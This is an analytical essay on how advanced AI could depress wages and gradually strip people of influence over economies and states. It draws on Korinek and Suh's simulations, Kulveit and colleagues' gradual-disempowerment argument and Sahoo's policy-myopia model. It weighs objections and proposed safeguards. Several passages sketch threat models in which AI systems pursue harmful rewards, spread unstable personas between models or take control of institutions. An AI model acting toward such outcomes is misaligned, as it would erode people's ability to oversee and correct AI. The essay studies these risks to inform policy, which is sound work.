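Automation makes workers richer until machines can do about 82% of tasks, because workers can leave the automated tasks to machines and concentrate on the rest. As they crowd into fewer tasks, the crowding eventually outweighs this gain. At 91%, there is too little human-only work to employ everyone. Some workers have to return to tasks that machines also do, where they earn only what it would cost to use a machine, and competition brings everyone else's wage down to the same level. Between 82% and 91%, the wage falls by 85% while output rises by about a third.

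This example holds capital fixed. In reality people would build more machines, which would make the remaining human tasks more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race in which automation tends to pull wages down and new capital pushes them up. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | What happens to wages |
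|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and never run out | They rise indefinitely, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but never all | They collapse, then start growing again after about nine years |

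These scenarios differ mainly in whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. The argument for a limit is that the brain has finite computing capacity, and the argument against is that law or custom might permanently keep some tasks out of machines' reach. The fourth scenario shows that wages can collapse even if machines never learn to do everything.

In this model, a wage collapse means that a worker earns no more than a machine doing the same work, which isn't necessarily a starvation wage. If AI also speeds up research, workers and machines both become more productive and wages can start rising again. Scarce land or minerals have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh assume that these resources receive a tenth of the economy's income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. They expect both effects but don't model them together, so the long-run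 level of wages after full automation remains open.

### Income from other sources

In this example, Korinek and Suh assume a single typical household that owns all the capital and does all the work. Its total income rises from 8.2 to 11 even though its wage falls from 6.8 to 1. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and someone with none would lose 85% of their income.

People might regain some of the lost wages through jobs that others prefer a human to do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. In the example above, reserving 18% of tasks for people would keep the wage at its peak of 6.8. Output would be about a quarter lower than under full automation, and income from capital would be 1.3 instead of 10, so owners of capital would have a strong reason to oppose the rule. In a simulation where a government holds automation back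 to keep wages growing, the loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced.

A preference for human workers may not last either. Korinek and Suh point out that if machines become demonstrably fairer than human judges, people may find it hard to defend leaving cases to humans. Robots might also become so hard to tell from people that customers can't act on their preference. Nostalgic jobs, which exist because some customers like being served by a person, also need customers with money to spend. They spread income from owners to workers, but can't replace that income if owners would rather buy something else.

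Owning capital is the most direct replacement. Hanson's retired investors live on their capital, and anyone who owned an average share of the machines in the example would be better off after full automation than at any earlier point. But someone whose savings grew by 5% a year in an economy growing by 18% would be 2.7 times as rich after 20 years, while their share of the economy would be less than a tenth of what it was. They could buy far more of anything that machines make cheaply, but if land prices rose with the economy, they could afford less than a tenth as much land.

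There is also a political argument against relying on ownership. Courts and police enforce property rights, so these rights protect people only while those who control the courts and police respect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites an essay in which Millidge argues that capital doesn't keep its owners in power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

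One reply is that the aristocrats had the wrong assets. A family that had owned a small share of every new factory as well as its land would have kept up, and people today can buy funds that hold shares in thousands of companies. But these funds would exclude companies that stay private, and most people have little to invest. Another reply is that the aristocrats lost their dominance but kept some of their property. On this view, people might keep an income but would still lose power. The aristocrats also lived in a country where the people who held power wanted secure property themselves. Hanson expects his ems to want the same, but whether other kinds of machine would depends on their goals.

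People who own nothing would need a public dividend, such as the one in *Plan A*. In the example, owners receive 10 for each worker, so a government would have to collect 58% of this income to restore someone without capital to the peak wage. Collecting 15%, the share Dynan and colleagues expect the American government to take of income from capital, would raise that person's income only from 1 to 2.5. A high tax might also discourage people from building more machines. There would be enough income to fund the dividend, but it is harder to explain why the people or systems that control that income would keep sharing it.

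### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling and without anyone planning it. They use "alignment" more broadly than AI developers do, for how well any system gives people what they want, including an economy or a government. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly.
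2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first becomes weaker too.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, such as designing addictive products, and AI will pursue the same rewards more effectively.
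5. Each system influences the others. A company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to lobby for weaker labour laws.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to survive.

Step 2 is the most original part of the argument. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore serve ordinary people mainly because those people have wages to spend. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies will turn to other buyers, perhaps the AI industry, which needs land, energy and computers.

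Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed the communities holding it used to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a successful idea could be. That limit no longer applies once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early example "Sydney", an unstable personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it became training data, and other companies' models now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The researchers say the harm so far is small, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows that a pattern can pass between AI systems but not that it can keep spreading without human interest.

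A state that lives on taxes shows how the steps might fit together:

1. **Dependence.** The state needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers to defend it. It has reason to educate these people and some reason to listen to them, even if it is a dictatorship.
2. **A new source of money.** AI does more of the work, and revenue comes increasingly from AI companies' profits. Schools and hospitals now cost money without adding much to the tax base.
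3. **Automation of the state.** Rival countries use AI to run their administrations and armed forces, so this one does too. Officials and soldiers who might have refused an order lose their jobs.
4. **Reversed dependence.** The state pays unemployed citizens an income. It no longer needs their taxes, but they need its payments.
5. **Empty procedures.** Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws, and anyone who wants to check them needs another AI system to explain them. Surveillance lets the police stop protests before they start.
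6. **Neglect.** When citizens' wishes conflict with something else the state wants, ignoring them costs it very little.

Kulveit and colleagues say that using the state to repair the economy shifts the burden onto the state, which is under the same pressures. This is a problem for anyone who sees a dividend as the answer to lost wages. A government might have less leverage over citizens who owned shares in a national fund outright than over citizens who received a yearly grant, although it could still change the law that protects the fund.

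The best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that a government that doesn't tax its citizens can more easily ignore them and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway, however, became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its institutions were already strong when it found the oil, which suggests that countries with good institutions could survive a similar change. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so there is no precedent for what happens when that need disappears.

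Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than now but have a shrinking say in how the world develops. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Steps 1 to 5 make relative disempowerment plausible. Absolute disempowerment also requires assuming that nobody and nothing with power cares enough to leave people a very small share of a very large economy.

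Researchers have begun to look for early signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, counts taking an AI's advice as a loss only when the person ends up with, for instance, a distorted picture of reality or judgements that aren't really their own. The proposed link to the larger argument is competition. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with colleagues who use AI, and if those colleagues are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, such work will spread. This is a hypothesis about what individual cases could add up to, and chatbot conversations can't confirm it.

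### Policy myopia: evidence or a model?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific cause, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect hidden long-term risks. Sahoo thinks AI would make this policy myopia worse by promoting whatever attracts the most attention. Officials would then rush from crisis to crisis, find human deliberation too slow, and delegate more to AI. Their ability to judge its decisions would decline, so they would delegate still more. The AI systems would keep pursuing the values people gave them years earlier, and nobody would be competent to update those values.

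The model expresses this in one main equation:

*Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α)*

Here *C* is the capacity of human institutions to question AI decisions, *D* is the share of decisions they delegate, and *δ* is the yearly loss from delegation. The last term, *α*, is the loss from lack of practice and applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo sets *δ* at 8% and *α* at 9%. If people delegate everything, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in under four years. In the simulations, institutions lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after anywhere from 8 to 50 years if decay is faster or slower.

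Sahoo's equation has no term for training new experts or reopening an office, so capacity can never increase, and any lasting delegation must eventually lead to a point of no return. Changing the rates changes only when that point arrives. Sahoo treats its appearance at every setting as a sign that the result is robust, but it follows from the form of the equation.

The rates come from research on other subjects, including outsourced manufacturing, private prisons and human memory. The only historical test uses the American federal budget. Sahoo sorted spending into prevention and crisis response and found that prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024, from $150 billion to $92 billion after adjusting for inflation. Sahoo also puts the $150 billion at about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spends trillions. Even with correct figures, a fall in prevention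 spending would not show that officials had lost expertise, and AI was not allocating the budget in those years.

The paper therefore offers a model but no evidence about AI. Its core idea, that people lose skills they stop using, is reasonable, and GO-Science includes it in Augmented Growth. But the model only assumes that institutions would fail to notice the loss and retrain people.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

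The most hopeful objection is that aligned AI could represent people better than they represent themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might handle complex problems better and leave people with more effective control. Someone who hires a good lawyer hands over many decisions but is more likely to get what they want. AI representatives could also warn citizens that they were losing influence and suggest how to respond.

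Kulveit and colleagues include such representatives among their own proposals, but they reply that every AI system could do what its owner asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. Suppose two rival companies each ask an honest AI whether to replace their staff. Each AI correctly answers yes, because the other company will do it anyway. Better advice doesn't help either company unless both can agree to hold back and enforce the agreement. AI might make such agreements easier to negotiate and monitor, but only among parties that want them. Representation also depends on who gives the AI its orders, because a system aligned with a minister isn't necessarily aligned with the voters.

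Voters could also use legislation to tax AI companies, reserve certain decisions for people and guarantee an income, and the polls suggest that human control of AI would be popular. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to these problems as they emerge. Many accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that they won't, which is a weak point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, notes that such writers assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress by leading to strikes, new laws or a change of government.

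One objection to relying on protective laws is that voters may act too late. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise almost sevenfold before they collapse, and they don't start to fall until machines can do more than four-fifths of all work. If voters wait until then, workers will be about to lose the power to strike. Another objection is that a law that gives up a lot of income creates a strong incentive to evade it and, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota also warn, may leave a country behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such laws would work only with international coordination. These problems make protective laws difficult to maintain but don't show that they must fail, since countries have kept expensive labour and environmental laws for decades despite competition.

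A further objection is that people can be dependent and still have political power. Pensioners live on other people's work, and in many democracies politicians compete hard for their votes. Working citizens also have less control than the argument seems to imply, since even a large majority can't simply order a company to switch off a data centre. A society of voters living on dividends might be no less democratic than the present one.

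Pensioners show that legal rights can last without economic usefulness. But they live among workers who are their children or who expect to grow old themselves, and human police and judges protect their rights. A whole population of dependants would have no such workers to sympathise with it. Similarly, today's bureaucracies may ignore people's wishes, but they need enough healthy and cooperative people to staff them. The example of pensioners therefore doesn't show that rights would last if the institutions enforcing them no longer needed anybody.

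Together, these exchanges support a limited version of the argument, which is that automation would remove one reason powerful institutions have for treating people well. Other reasons, including law, habit, affection and the machines' own goals, might be enough to keep institutions doing so, and the argument can't rule that out.

### Authority, influence and welfare

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by losing power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates the question of what it means for AI to gain power and people to lose it from the question of what would have to be true for one to cause the other. It also helps to separate three things that people might keep:

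- **Formal authority** is the legal right to decide. The test is whose signature or vote a decision requires.
- **Real influence** is the ability to affect what happens. The test is whether the outcome would change if people wanted something else.
- **Welfare** is how well people's lives go, including their health, comfort and security.

Any of these can exist without the others. The managers in Take-Off who rubber-stamp AI decisions have authority but little influence. A lobbyist may have influence without authority, and a well-kept pet has welfare but almost no authority or influence. The table applies the three tests to the main scenarios. Its entries are judgements about most people, and some are uncertain because the stories give too little detail.

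| Scenario | Formal authority | Real influence | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth (GO-Science) | Kept | Mostly kept | Good |
| Transformation Economy (GO-Science) | Kept | Shrinking | Poor for many who lose their jobs |
| Take-Off (GO-Science) | Kept | Mostly lost | Very unequal, with a risk of catastrophe |
| Hyperpower (Canadian workshop) | Depends on who controls the AI | Lost, unless the controllers accept limits | Depends on the controllers |
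| Relative disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Kept | Mostly lost | Good |
| Absolute disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Lost or meaningless | Lost | Poor |
| *Plan A* | Kept for ordinary policy | Kept for as long as the AI systems allow | High, especially for Americans |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Uncertain | Lost to a small committee | Good |
| Cognitive Revolution (CFG) | Partly kept | Limited | Good |
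| Loss of Control (CFG) | Lost | Lost | Comfortable, but confined |
| Em economy (Hanson) | Kept over their own property | Mostly lost | Good for those with investments |
| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | Lost | Lost, except over private life | High, but perhaps without purpose |
| Gatekeeper (Tegmark) | Kept | Kept, except over superintelligence | Limited by the available technology |

In several scenarios people live comfortably but decide almost nothing, so their welfare is a poor guide to their influence. Formal authority is no better a guide, because it often remains after people have lost influence. A government therefore can't tell whether its citizens are losing control by checking that elections still take place and incomes are still rising.

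Some people would gladly give up influence for welfare. A person who finds politics tiresome might see the benevolent dictator as an improvement, apart from the purpose problem. But people also use influence to protect their welfare if something goes wrong. Without it, they depend on whoever is in charge staying kind and competent.

### Institutions that could preserve influence

Measurement would have to come first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and AI's share of GDP, separately from that of ordinary capital. Sahoo would also count how often people challenge AI recommendations. Fewer challenges could mean either that officials have given up or that the AI has improved. To help tell which, governments could insert known errors into some recommendations and record how many their officials catch.

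Other proposals limit what AI may do. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' right to own assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important fields. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to avoid them grows as they sacrifice more income. Korinek and Suh's economic simulation of slower automation illustrates the same problem.

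Sahoo recommends deliberate inefficiency. Organisations that work on prevention would have constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. People would have to make some important decisions without relying on AI, so that they stay capable of making them. Other rules would restrict corporate political speech and the flow of money between sectors, to stop a loss of influence in one part of society from spreading to the rest.

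Keeping people in practice leads to more mistakes if AI makes better decisions than they do. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 applications a year, and AI is right 99% of the time while officials are right 90% of the time. If officials decide 500 of the applications alone, they will make about 50 mistakes where the AI would have made five, so about 45 more applicants will get the wrong decision. The agency could avoid many of these mistakes by having the AI review each case after the official has committed to an answer, although officials might then take less care.

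Protected budgets have a different drawback, because a rule that only a supermajority can change would preserve today's idea of which risks matter. Sahoo's own paper warns against locking in outdated values. The proposed remedy is many separate forums, in different regions and generations, where people keep debating what they want. But a forum gives people influence only if some institution has to act on its conclusions.

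Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen democracy with faster and more representative procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They doubt that giving voters more power would be enough, because what voters want can drift if AI shapes what they read and believe. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals therefore still need testing, and governments could test several now, while officials can still do the work without AI.
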